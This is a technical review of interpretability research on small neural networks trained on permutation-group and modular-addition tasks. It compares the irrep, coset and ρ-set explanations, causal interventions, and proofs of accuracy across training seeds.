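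The second kind of evidence is that the embeddings and unembeddings lie almost entirely in the subspaces of a few irreps. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence of lookup tables of the irreps' matrices. Stander and colleagues confirmed the concentration but found a lookup table only for the sign irrep. The concentration follows from cosets. A list that is constant on the cosets of H_1 contains only five different values, and once we subtract their average, the list lies entirely in the standard irrep's subspace. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example already average zero, so projecting that neuron's weights onto irreps would show only the standard irrep.

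A list that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can contain an irrep only if the whole subgroup fixes some non-zero vector in the irrep. But most lists in the standard irrep's subspace are not constant on the cosets of any H_i, so finding a neuron's cosets gives more information about it than finding its irrep.

Third, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, again except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity with a tiny error, but a coset circuit would allow the same recovery. The 25 tests correspond to the 25 entries of the permutation matrix of ab, each of which is 1 if ab sends a particular object to a particular place and 0 otherwise. The standard irrep is this matrix with one direction removed.

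So the two teams can agree that the hidden layer's activity contains ρ(ab) and still disagree about how the network computes it. Matrix multiplication would compute one entry of the permutation matrix by multiplying five entries of a's matrix by five entries of b's and adding the products. The (H_1, H_5) neuron instead compares two places by checking whether two numbers cancel. The descriptions overlap in finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer, which is one reason Wu and colleagues later tried to reconcile them.

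The last kind of evidence, that deleting the key irreps damages the network, is consistent with both accounts because a coset circuit stores its information in the same subspaces.

### What each account leaves unexplained

Stander and colleagues also list findings that the representation algorithm does not predict. The main one is the coset concentration of individual neurons, which the very low scores strongly support.

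Another piece of evidence is that the output weights of neurons that detect the same coset had an average correlation of 0.814. For neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate, such as H_1 and H_2, the average was −0.002, about the same as for unrelated neurons. The paper concludes that the network groups neurons by coset and not by irrep. The high correlation supports that conclusion, but the near-zero one is weaker evidence, because different entries of an irrep's matrix are also uncorrelated over the group. Neurons that handled different entries of one matrix product could therefore have unrelated output weights too.

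Stander and colleagues also argue that the accounts cannot be equivalent because S_5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps. Conjugate subgroups play the same role in the task, however, so it is fairer to count them as one kind, which leaves 19. It is more relevant that one kind of subgroup can be associated with different irreps. Circuits based on D_10, the ten symmetries of a pentagon, used one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the other in the rest. Stander and colleagues say that these circuits behave identically and that the representation account would wrongly treat them as different.

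This is true of the cosets that the neurons detect, but need not be true of the logits. The characters of the two five-dimensional irreps have opposite signs on odd permutations, so if the logits follow these characters, the two circuits rank wrong answers differently. The coset account also has a gap. A list that is constant on the 12 cosets of D_10 can contain both of these irreps and the sign irrep, but the trained neurons used only one, because their coset values made the contributions of the others cancel. Stander and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why this always happens. A theory based on irreps at least makes this natural, since the 2026 theory of spectral learning proves that neurons in an idealised network settle on one irrep.

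On the other hand, cosets may explain why none of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S_5 learned the six-dimensional irrep, despite its large margin. The subgroup table compiled by Stander and colleagues suggests a reason. For each irrep, we can look up the subgroup with the fewest cosets whose membership pattern includes it:

| Irrep | Fewest cosets | How often the 50 networks learned it |
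|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 5 | Among the two most common |
| One five-dimensional irrep | 6 | Less often |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | Less often |
| Standard-sign | 10 | Less often |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | Never |

A subgroup with more cosets requires more tests, and therefore more neurons. This fits the overall order and explains why networks learned standard more often than standard-sign, though both have four dimensions. It does not explain why the two five-dimensional irreps were about equally common.

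The last item on the paper's list is a set of interventions on the trained networks. In one of them, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss.

### Reactions and later evidence

Chughtai and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had seen a hint of the same structure when they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. The plots showed clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup of 12 permutations. The subgroup varied between runs, and they left open whether the clusters meant anything, partly because t-SNE gives different pictures each time. The critique's acknowledgements thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling the team to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". The two teams were therefore in contact, but this doesn't show that Chughtai and colleagues accepted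 the conclusion.

In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues report that coset and approximate coset circuits also play a key role in networks that learn to combine the rotations and reflections of regular polygons. This result from another family of groups gives some support to the conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but it is only a step towards testing it.

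## What can causal interventions show about these networks?

A causal intervention changes something inside a trained network to test a prediction about how it works. Stander and colleagues argue that observing a network isn't enough, because more than one theory can fit the same observations. They became confident in the coset account only after intervening on their 128 S_5 networks in ways that, under that account, should either break the circuit or leave it intact.

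However, a successful prediction favours the coset explanation over the matrix multiplication explanation only if the two predict different results. To check how specific the results were, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition mod 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no useful subgroups, so these networks cannot be using coset circuits of the kind proposed for S_5.

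### The same interventions on two groups

The second column gives the coset account's prediction where the S_5 study states or implies one.

| Change to the network | Predicted effect | S_5 accuracy | S_5 loss | Mod 53 accuracy | Mod 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap left and right embeddings | Failure | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | Failure | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
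| Reverse the sign of the right embedding | Failure | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | None | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | Improvement | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise of size 0.1, centred at 0 | – | 99.99% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.075 |
| Add noise of size 1, centred at 0 | – | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.83 |
| Add noise of size 1, centred at +1 | Harm | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
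| Add noise of size 1, centred at −1 | Harm | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

(The control study prints the last row's label as a mean of 1 and a spread of −1. This is evidently a slip, because a spread cannot be negative.)

The mod-53 networks had less training, so their losses start higher, but the interventions affected both groups in the same way. Wu and colleagues conclude that the S_5 results are consistent with the coset account but provide little evidence for it. The tests could still have provided strong evidence against it. For example, if replacing the ReLU had ruined the networks' performance, they could not have been relying on the proposed pairs of opposite neurons.

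### Why the results do not single out cosets

The swap sends each embedding through weights that the network learned for the other one. If the swap had only exchanged the roles of a and b, the S_5 networks would have computed ba, which equals ab for 840 of the 14,400 pairs, and their accuracy would have been 5.8 per cent. Their actual accuracy was 1 per cent, close to the 0.8 per cent expected from guessing. Any network that solves S_5 has to treat its two inputs differently, because their order matters, so the swap would damage it whatever its algorithm. The mod-53 networks also failed, even though a + b = b + a, because they had learned separate embeddings and weights for the two inputs.

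The matrix multiplication and coset explanations predict the same effects from changing the inputs' signs. If ρ(a) becomes −ρ(a), the product becomes −ρ(ab), and the character that supplies the logits changes sign. The right answer then has the lowest logit, which would explain why accuracy fell to 0 per cent rather than to chance. Reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. In modular addition, reversing the sign of one input's wave shifts its phase by half a turn. The output phase should equal the sum of the two input phases, so the wave in the logits also changes sign, and the right answer again has the lowest logit.

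Stander and colleagues present the absolute-value result as evidence that the representation account does not explain. Wu and colleagues explain it with the identity

ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2.

A neuron's input x is the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. The x/2 terms, summed over all neurons, therefore add a function of a and c, plus a function of b and c, to the logit for c. Neither function can identify the right answer on its own, because knowing only a or only b gives no information about which c is right. These terms cancel exactly in the circuit that Wu and colleagues propose for S_5, and they also cancel in modular addition when the neurons' phases are evenly spread.

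If only the |x|/2 terms matter, replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the neurons' contribution to the logits, which widens the gap between the right answer's logit and the wrong ones. Doubling that gap squares a wrong answer's probability relative to the right one, so squaring the original loss gives a rough estimate of the new loss. For mod 53 the estimate is 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. For S_5 it is 3.9 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the measured value, but the loss falls below the estimate when several wrong answers share the remaining probability.

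Reversing both signs tests the same property, because |−x| = |x|, so the two interventions are not independent evidence. The four-neuron circuit for multiplying signs also passes the absolute-value test, giving 4st instead of 2st. The only reason the representation account doesn't predict the result is that it doesn't specify how the ReLUs multiply.

He and colleagues made similar replacements in networks trained on modular addition. Accuracy stayed perfect with |x|, x² or x⁴ and fell to near zero with x or x³. The functions that worked give the same value for x and −x, as we would expect if the networks depend on the |x| part of the ReLU.

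The noise results also have a simple explanation without cosets. A ReLU blocks noise when its input is well below zero and passes it on when the input is above zero. Pushing the inputs down therefore silences more neurons along with their noise, while pushing them up lets more noise through. In both groups, noise centred at +1 did the most harm. Noise centred at −1 did about as much harm as that centred at 0 in the S_5 networks, and slightly less in the mod-53 networks.

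McCracken and colleagues would say the mod-53 networks use approximate cosets, so the control excludes only exact ones. But this doesn't make the interventions more informative, because the explanations above don't depend on either kind of coset.

### Tests on which the accounts disagree

An interchange intervention is a more specific test. The researcher proposes an algorithm that computes some intermediate value and guesses which part of the network carries that value. The researcher then runs the network on one question but replaces that part's activity with its activity on a second question. The network should give the answer that the algorithm would give if its intermediate value were replaced with the one from the second question. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of question pairs for which it does.

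The replacement values are ones that the network produces on real inputs, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out, whereas noise can put neurons into states that they never normally reach. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) focused on pairs for which the replacement should change the answer, since the test is easy to pass when the replacement should change nothing. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but doesn't establish that the match is exact. For S_5, researchers could at least test all 207 million ordered pairs of questions.

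To distinguish the two accounts of S_5, the replacement also has to be made before the ReLU. Under both accounts, the hidden layer's activity after the ReLU should contain ρ(ab), so exchanging that information between two questions would have the same predicted effect.

One possible intervention is resampling, which replaces whatever should be irrelevant under a hypothesis with its value from another input. On the coset account, the left input to an (H_1, H_5) neuron depends only on which place's contents a moves to the front. We could therefore replace a, for that neuron alone, with any of the 23 other permutations that move the same place's contents to the front, and the logits should not change. They generally would change if the neuron used an arbitrary combination of the standard irrep's matrix entries. The very low coset scores already suggest that most neurons would pass, so this test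 would mainly be useful for the rest.

Shuffling the neurons' input values could help distinguish a circuit that uses coset tests from one that multiplies matrices. The coset test needs the left and right inputs to cancel when two places match, but the particular values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are not essential. If we shuffle them among the five places on the left and apply the same shuffle to the opposite values on the right, matching places still cancel. We could do this separately for each of the 25 tests, using the same shuffle for both neurons in a pair. In the idealised 50-neuron circuit, the right answer would still get a logit of 0 and every other candidate a negative one, so accuracy would stay at 100 per cent. A circuit that multiplies matrices adds products from several neurons, and their lists of values have to fit together for the sum to be an entry of ρ(ab). Separate shuffles would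 disrupt that fit and probably cause mistakes.

No published study seems to have tried either test on these networks. Most work with interchange interventions concerns language models and ordinary arithmetic. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares rival accounts of how GPT-2 small adds three numbers, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that a Llama model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

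### Four ways to multiply a sequence of permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas give the clearest example on a group task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They trained transformers to read sequences of 100 permutations from S_3 or S_5 and give the running product after each one. They then predicted how networks using each of four algorithms would respond to the same intervention.

The intervention uses two sequences that differ only in their first permutation. The researcher runs the network on the second sequence but, at one layer, replaces the activity at the first few positions with activity from the first sequence. If those positions carry everything the network still needs to know about the first permutation, its final answer changes to the first sequence's answer. The number of positions needed depends on the algorithm:

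| Algorithm | Method | Positions needed after layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Multiplies from left to right, one permutation per layer | 2, 3, 4 |
| Associative | Multiplies neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs | 2, 4, 8 |
| Parallel | Finds the whole product in a fixed number of layers | The whole sequence, once those layers have finished |
| Parity-associative | Finds early whether the product is even or odd, and the rest associatively | 2, 4, 8 if both products have the same parity; otherwise the whole sequence once parity is known |

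The results matched the associative pattern in some networks and the parity-associative pattern in others, even when the runs differed only in the order of their training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights.

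The team knew of no precedent for the parity-associative algorithm, so they may have proposed it after seeing some of the results. But other evidence supports it. Linear classifiers could read the parity from the middle layers of the parity-associative networks, and some attention heads in these networks focused on odd permutations. The team found no such heads in the associative networks. The two kinds also behaved differently on longer sequences, where the parity-associative networks kept getting the parity right after they had begun to get the full product wrong.

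This is good evidence that training runs can differ in more than their choice of features. But Li and colleagues describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm. The patterns show the order in which a network combines permutations, but not whether it uses cosets or matrices to multiply any two of them.

### Moving parts between seeds

Another approach is to transplant part of one seed's network into another's. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026) does this with one-layer transformers trained on addition and multiplication mod 59 that had not yet generalised. The method treats all of a network's weights as one vector and splits it into a norm (its length) and a direction. It combines the norm from one seed with the direction from another, continues training, and compares the embedding's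 final spectrum with those of the two original networks.

Ten independent pairs of seeds for each task gave 40 combinations. In all 40, the final spectrum was closer to the spectrum of the network that supplied the direction. As a control, Truong replaced the second seed's direction with a random direction at the same angle from the first seed's. The final spectra were then not consistently closer to either network's.

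This is less surprising than it sounds, because combining seed B's direction with seed A's norm only multiplies every weight in seed B's network by the same number. The result shows that this rescaling doesn't change the network's final spectrum, and that the network is already moving towards that spectrum before it generalises.

Mixing the two directions was more informative. As Truong moved in steps from A's direction to B's while keeping A's norm, the final spectrum switched abruptly from resembling A's to resembling B's. On addition, the switch came 24 to 30 per cent of the way to B when A had a high norm, and 64 to 89 per cent of the way when A had a low norm. Truong concludes that a high norm makes a network's frequencies easier to overwrite. But the selection favoured pairs with large differences in norm, so a high-norm A probably came with a low-norm B. The low-norm networks were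 also closer to generalising, so the final spectrum could simply tend to resemble that of whichever network was further along.

The experiment compares spectra, so it doesn't show whether networks trained from two different seeds combine their frequencies in the same way. To find out, we could exchange components between the trained networks. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, transfers activity in both directions between two frozen networks and measures their similarity by how they then behave. The case studies include number tasks in recurrent networks, but not group composition.

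On modular addition, the outcome of transplanting activity from one network into another would depend on the map used to translate it. Suppose one network represents the sum with waves at frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another with waves at 40, 44 and 53. No linear map can turn the first set into the second, so a linear transplant would fail even if both networks used the same algorithm. A flexible non-linear map could compute the sum from the first set and produce the second, but it could do this for any network that represents the sum, whatever its algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows how easily such maps succeed. In its experiments, they perfectly matched a proposed algorithm to four of five seeds of a Pythia language model.

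Relabelling the numbers allows a stricter test. In a one-hidden-layer network with p = 113, multiplying every number by 20 turns a group of neurons with frequency 2 into one with frequency 40. We could relabel the first network's group, substitute it for the second network's frequency-40 group, and adjust its overall strength. If the two groups worked the same way, the second network's logits would hardly change. If one were more like a clock and the other more like a pizza, the logits would change most for inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle. No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind.

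## Can a proof of accuracy decide between rival explanations?

Running a network for S_5 on all 14,400 questions gives its exact accuracy. Wu and colleagues used this known figure to test explanations. An explanation that describes a network's weights well enough should allow a proof of the network's accuracy that takes less work than trying every question. They tested the coset explanation and a new one of their own, which combines cosets with irreps.

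### Vectors that an irrep permutes

The new explanation is based on ρ-sets. For an irrep ρ, a ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that multiplication by ρ(g) permutes for every group element g.

The standard irrep of S_5 can be built from the five unit vectors along the axes of five-dimensional space, which the permutations shuffle. Removing the direction in which all coordinates are equal leaves five vectors in a four-dimensional space. The first is (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), and each of the others has the 0.8 in a different position. They have the same length and any two are about 104 degrees apart, so they are evenly spaced on a sphere. A permutation that moves object 2 to place 4 turns the second vector into the fourth.

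Wu and colleagues found such sets in the weights of trained networks. Each neuron's three lists had the form wᵀρ(g)v or a close variant. They sorted the vectors v into clusters and checked that ρ permuted the cluster centres. The centres were the four corners of a tetrahedron in a network trained on S_4 and the twelve corners of an icosahedron in one trained on A_5.

### The ρ-set circuit

For a ρ-set B and a fixed vector w, the circuit computes

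logit(c) = −Σ vᵀρ(c)v′ · ReLU(vᵀρ(a)w − wᵀρ(b)v′),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of vectors v and v′ in B. Each pair has its own neuron, or several neurons that add up to one. The factor −vᵀρ(c)v′ is the neuron's output weight for candidate c, and the two terms inside the ReLU are its responses to a and b. The vector w is the same for every pair.

With the five vectors for S_5, we can describe this using objects and places. Let h(i), the height of place i, be the dot product of w with the i-th vector. The neuron for the i-th and j-th vectors has two responses. Its response to a is the height of the place whose contents a moves to place i, and its response to b is minus the height of the place where b puts object j. If the two places are the same, the responses cancel, and ab puts object j in place i. If the first place is higher, the neuron fires and lowers the logit of every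 candidate that puts object j in place i, while slightly raising the others.

This is a coset test like those Stander and colleagues found. Their (H_1, H_5) neuron is the case i = 1, j = 5, with heights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The ρ-set circuit needs only one neuron per test instead of two with opposite signs, so 25 neurons can replace the 50 in the idealised coset circuit.

### Why one question stands for all of them

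Since ρ permutes the vectors in B, we can rename them. Put p = ρ(a)⁻¹v and q = ρ(b)v′. As v and v′ run through all pairs in B, so do p and q, and the formula becomes

logit(c) = −Σ pᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)q · ReLU(wᵀp − wᵀq).

The inputs no longer appear inside the ReLU. The logit now depends on a, b and c only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance and write the combination as x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Because of it, all 14,400 questions produce the same 120 logits, assigned to the candidates in different orders. The renaming works only if w is the same for every pair and no pair is missing.

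The formula also shows roughly why the right answer scores highest. For the right answer, each term contains the plain dot product pᵀq, which is largest when p = q. The ReLU is zero in the terms where p = q, so the largest dot products never count against the right answer.

For the five vectors we can be exact. If g stands for a⁻¹cb⁻¹, the formula simplifies to

logit(c) = constant − ½ Σⱼ |h(g(j)) − h(j)|.

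For the right answer, g leaves every place where it is, so that answer loses nothing. Every other candidate loses at least the smallest gap between two heights. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer has the highest logit for any w, although another candidate would tie with it if two heights were equal.

As in the 50-neuron coset circuit, a candidate loses more for some mistakes than for others. With the heights above, it loses 2 if g swaps the places with heights 4 and 2, and 8 if g swaps those with heights 4 and −4. Two seeds with different heights can therefore give the wrong answers different logits, even if they use the same irrep and the same five vectors.

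### How the irrep and coset accounts fit together

The irrep account rests on irrep sparsity, and the coset account rests on coset concentration. Wu and colleagues prove that a list has both properties exactly when it is a projected ρ-set. A projected ρ-set is a list of the form f(g) = wᵀρ(g)v, where v belongs to a ρ-set and some non-identity group element fixes v.

One direction is easy to prove. Only the entries of ρ(g) vary in the formula, so the list is irrep-sparse. The elements that fix v form a subgroup. All the elements in a left coset of this subgroup send v to the same place, so f is constant on each left coset. For the fifth vector, the subgroup is H_5, the permutations that fix object 5.

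For the other direction, suppose f is constant on the cosets of a subgroup H. We can build a space with one axis for each coset. The group permutes these axes, and f(g) is the dot product of a fixed vector with the axis to which g moves H's axis. This space splits into irreps, and f splits into one part for each. If f is also irrep-sparse, only the part for one irrep ρ is nonzero. Projecting the axes onto the part of the space for ρ gives a set of vectors that ρ permutes, which is the ρ-set.

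Neither property is enough alone. The character of the standard irrep is irrep-sparse, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. A list that is 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but not irrep-sparse, because it always contains the trivial irrep and at least one other. The two earlier teams had each described one property of the same structure, so their findings about single neurons were compatible.

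Neither earlier account explained how the neurons work together. The irrep account does not explain the ReLU step. The coset account requires the inputs to cancel when the product is in the right coset, but many sets of values would do that, and some would leave the neuron almost inactive when the product is elsewhere. It also leaves the output weights mostly unspecified and omits the output bias, which was large in practice. The ρ-set circuit specifies all of these.

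### Twenty-five neurons or a hundred

A ρ-set of n vectors has n² ordered pairs, so a complete circuit needs at least n² neurons. The standard irrep's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so its circuit needs 25. The standard-sign irrep also multiplies each matrix by the permutation's sign, so odd permutations reverse the vectors. Its smallest ρ-set therefore contains the five vectors and their negatives, and its circuit needs 100 of the hidden layer's 128 neurons. Wu and colleagues use this difference to explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard irrep more often. The six-dimensional irrep, which none of those networks learned, would need 400 neurons.

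Wu and colleagues say that the whole order of popularity follows the size of the smallest ρ-set, but the two five-dimensional irreps were about equally common even though they need 36 and 100 neurons. (The paper lists 12 vectors for the second, but the subgroup it gives has ten cosets, so ten vectors are enough.) Chughtai and colleagues also found that width made no noticeable difference between 32 and 256 neurons. If a complete circuit were essential, narrow networks could not have used the standard-sign irrep. Either they rarely did, or networks can work with an incomplete circuit.

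### From an explanation to a proof

The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, who tried it on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The verifier must be sound, meaning a false explanation can lower the bound but never push it above the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general test of explanations, because a more accurate one gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

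For the ρ-set explanation, Wu and colleagues' verifier works as follows:

1. It receives a label for each neuron, giving the neuron's irrep, ρ-set and vectors. It checks that the ρ-sets really are ρ-sets, that w is constant and that every pair has the same total weight. It then builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. It computes the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. Bi-equivariance makes the margin the same for every question, so one question is enough.
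3. For each of the 14,400 questions, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. This limit depends on the differences between the two sets of weights and on how active the neurons are, so there is no need to compute all 120 logits.
4. It counts the questions for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

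Suppose the margin is 10, and in the real network the right answer's logit is at most 3 lower and any wrong answer's is at most 4 higher. Then the right answer still leads by at least 3. If the limits were 6 and 5, the real network might still be right, but the proof would not count that question as correct.

Checking the network on every input takes time proportional to the number of neurons times the cube of the group's size. The verifier reduces the cube to a square. Looking up all the answers would also show that the network is accurate, but it would save no time, so an explanation gets credit only for structure that makes the check faster.

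### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S_5 with the same settings and the same training examples, so only the random initialization differed. All had near-perfect accuracy.

| Method | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Every question | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks without a known deviation | 91.7% | – |
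| Cosets | 0% | – |

The mean bound of 50.4 per cent is misleading because hardly any network was near it. The bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks and zero for roughly half. We can work out from the averages that a different 45 networks, those with a known deviation, contributed almost nothing to the mean, and that the remaining ten averaged between 54 and 77 per cent.

The time saving is modest and excludes the work of finding the ρ-sets. The clustering was fragile, so the team ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Choosing the best run can't produce a false guarantee, since the verifier is sound, but it means the 0.75 seconds measures how compact the explanation is, not how quickly anyone could certify a new network.

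The team inspected the networks whose bounds failed and found two departures from the formula. In some networks, w varied between neurons. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution, though the different versions of w still all lay in one plane. In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Either departure breaks the renaming step, so checking one question no longer covers all the others.

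The explanation fared worse on A_5, where 78 per cent of the networks had one of these deviations. On S_4, 48 per cent did. Missing pairs were more common where the ρ-sets were large compared with the group. Doubling the width to 256 neurons and reducing weight decay made no significant difference for A_5.

Replacing all the weights with the idealised ones lowered the loss in each of the 55 networks that fit the explanation. This is further evidence for the explanation, since it means the parts left out were slightly harmful. The team could not prove useful bounds on the loss itself, so the guarantees cover which answer the network ranks first but not how confident it is.

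### How much a failed proof counts

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation because it depends on the real weights being close to those the explanation specifies. A bound of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues point out. Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a verifier, and the translation may be needlessly pessimistic. *Compact Proofs* identifies small errors with no pattern as a related obstacle. These errors may largely cancel in the real network, but the proof has to assume the worst case, in which they add up.

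The 0 per cent for cosets means that the coset account, as this team formalised it, leaves too much of the network unspecified to prove anything about the network's accuracy. The coset verifier found a positive margin for its idealised networks, but its upper bound on their distance from the real ones was much larger. Training networks without an output bias, to match the coset account better, did not help. The result can't mean that networks with the standard irrep do not use cosets, because for that irrep the ρ-set circuit consists of coset tests.

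The proofs therefore show how complete each explanation is, but not whether "irreps" or "cosets" is the right name for what a neuron does. For a projected ρ-set, both names are correct.

### What this adds to comparing seeds

Every network that Wu and colleagues examined was irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated, so either of the two earlier tests would have put all 100 seeds in a single class. But only about half of the networks fit the full account of how the neurons combine.

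Theory published since then covers the part that the seeds share. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that single neurons in an idealised network learn a particular structure. This structure closely matches what Wu and colleagues had measured in their ReLU networks. But the theorem treats each neuron separately, so it does not imply the conditions that 45 of the seeds violated, which are that the neurons share one w and that every pair is present.

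Marchetti and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with unifying the two formalisms, and describe the rank-one matrices in their own construction as essentially equivalent to ρ-sets. That is true of the form wᵀρ(g)v, but a practical ρ-set circuit also needs a vector v with few images under the group. A typical vector in the standard irrep's space has 120 different images under S_5, and a complete circuit for it would need 14,400 neurons. The circuit is feasible because training finds vectors with only a few images.

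The other 45 networks have the same kinds of neurons, and nobody has yet fully explained how those neurons produce the right answers, so we can't conclude that these networks use a second algorithm.

### Modular addition as numerical integration

A complete ρ-set circuit for addition modulo 59 would need 59², or 3,481, neurons, because the smallest ρ-set for any frequency consists of 59 points on a circle. The transformers of Yip and colleagues have only 512 neurons for all their frequencies together. Each neuron instead contributes one rectangle, and the rectangles' total area approximates an integral. This method introduces the pizza's extra factor, which depends on a − b. For addition, a bi-equivariant network's logits would depend only on c − a − b, as the clock's do, so a pizza network is not bi-equivariant.

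Yip and colleagues also tested their explanation by proof, but they bounded the error in approximating the integral instead of the network's accuracy. They handled the x/2 part of the ReLU separately. For the |x|/2 part, the curve that the rectangles approximate has a slope of at most 2 for every input. Each rectangle has the correct height at its own neuron's phase, so its height elsewhere is off by at most twice the distance from that phase. Adding up these errors, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases, gives one limit that holds for every a, b and c. The time needed to compute this limit grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

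For the four key frequencies of their main network, the limit on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70. A limit of 1 would be useless, because replacing the whole sum with zero would also give a relative error of 1. The true errors were 0.03 to 0.05. Part of the gap comes from uneven phases. With the average spacing the team reports for frequency 12, perfectly even phases would lower the limit to about 0.2. The rest comes from assuming that the errors never cancel.

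They repeated the analysis on 151 seeds and got a result similar to the one for S_5. In 100 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons did not. Output phases were close to double the input phases at every key frequency in 78 of the 100 networks, and phases were roughly even by the team's criterion in 54. The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the measured errors were all below 0.1 for 295 of these. So most seeds integrate in this way, but some do it with gaps or extra neurons that the simple account doesn't cover.

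Wu and colleagues speculate that the S_5 networks with missing pairs similarly approximate the double sum with a sample of its terms. If so, complete and incomplete circuits would approximate the same calculation, the complete ones more accurately.

### Larger networks and statistical certificates

So far, people have written these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to applying them to larger models and tries to overcome it with crosscoders, which extract features shared by several layers of a network.

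Another option is to accept some chance of error. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes certificates that rest on a finite number of interventions and have a fixed chance α of being wrong. The average number of trials needed is at least log(1/α)/D, where D is the information each trial gives against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. With α at 5 per cent and D at 0.1, that minimum is about 30 trials. If two networks are perfectly accurate and the trials compare only their answers, D is zero and no number of trials is enough.

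One of their tests used 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence has contained an even or odd number of ones, which is repeated addition mod 2. All 30 reached perfect accuracy. The team then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer, requiring interchange interventions on those units to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks therefore store the answer differently, but even two networks with the same count could compute it in different ways.

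## Why do the tools give opposite verdicts on universality?

Two teams can measure similar networks correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about universality because their tools detect different kinds of differences. Comparing accuracy misses any difference that leaves the answers right, and comparing key frequencies misses differences in how the networks combine them. Every tool has a rule built in about which differences count, and studies often leave that rule unstated.

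### What each tool counts as the same

The last two rows of the table are general-purpose measures of similarity, explained further down.

| Tool | Part of the network it reads | Differences it ignores | Verdict it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Highest-scoring answers | Everything else | All seeds the same |
| List of key frequencies or irreps | Embedding, neuron-to-logit map or logits | Phases, strengths, how the network combines the features | Seeds differ, so no strong universality |
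| Fit to characters, restricted and excluded loss | Logits or neuron activity | Which features a seed uses, and any mechanism with output in the same subspace | One family of circuits |
| Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance | Logits and their response to the embeddings | Which frequencies a seed uses | Two algorithms, clock and pizza |
| Shape of each frequency's neuron group | Neuron inputs, layer by layer, and logits | Which frequency it is, and how strongly the activity fades with distance | One class of solutions |
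| Approximate cosets | Single neurons, each relabelled by its own frequency | Frequencies, how they relate to each other, clock or pizza | One abstract algorithm |
| Coset concentration | Input weights of single neurons | Which subgroups a seed uses, how its neurons work together | Coset circuits on S_5 and S_6 |
| ρ-set proof | All the weights | Which irreps and ρ-sets a seed uses, errors too small to change an answer | A full account of about half the S_5 seeds |
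| Exchange of activity between sequences | Each position and layer of a transformer | How the network multiplies any two permutations | Two algorithms |
| Logit correlation | All the logits | How the network computes them | Seeds partly agree |
| Centred kernel alignment | Activity of one layer | Order, rotation and overall scale of the neurons | Seeds partly agree |

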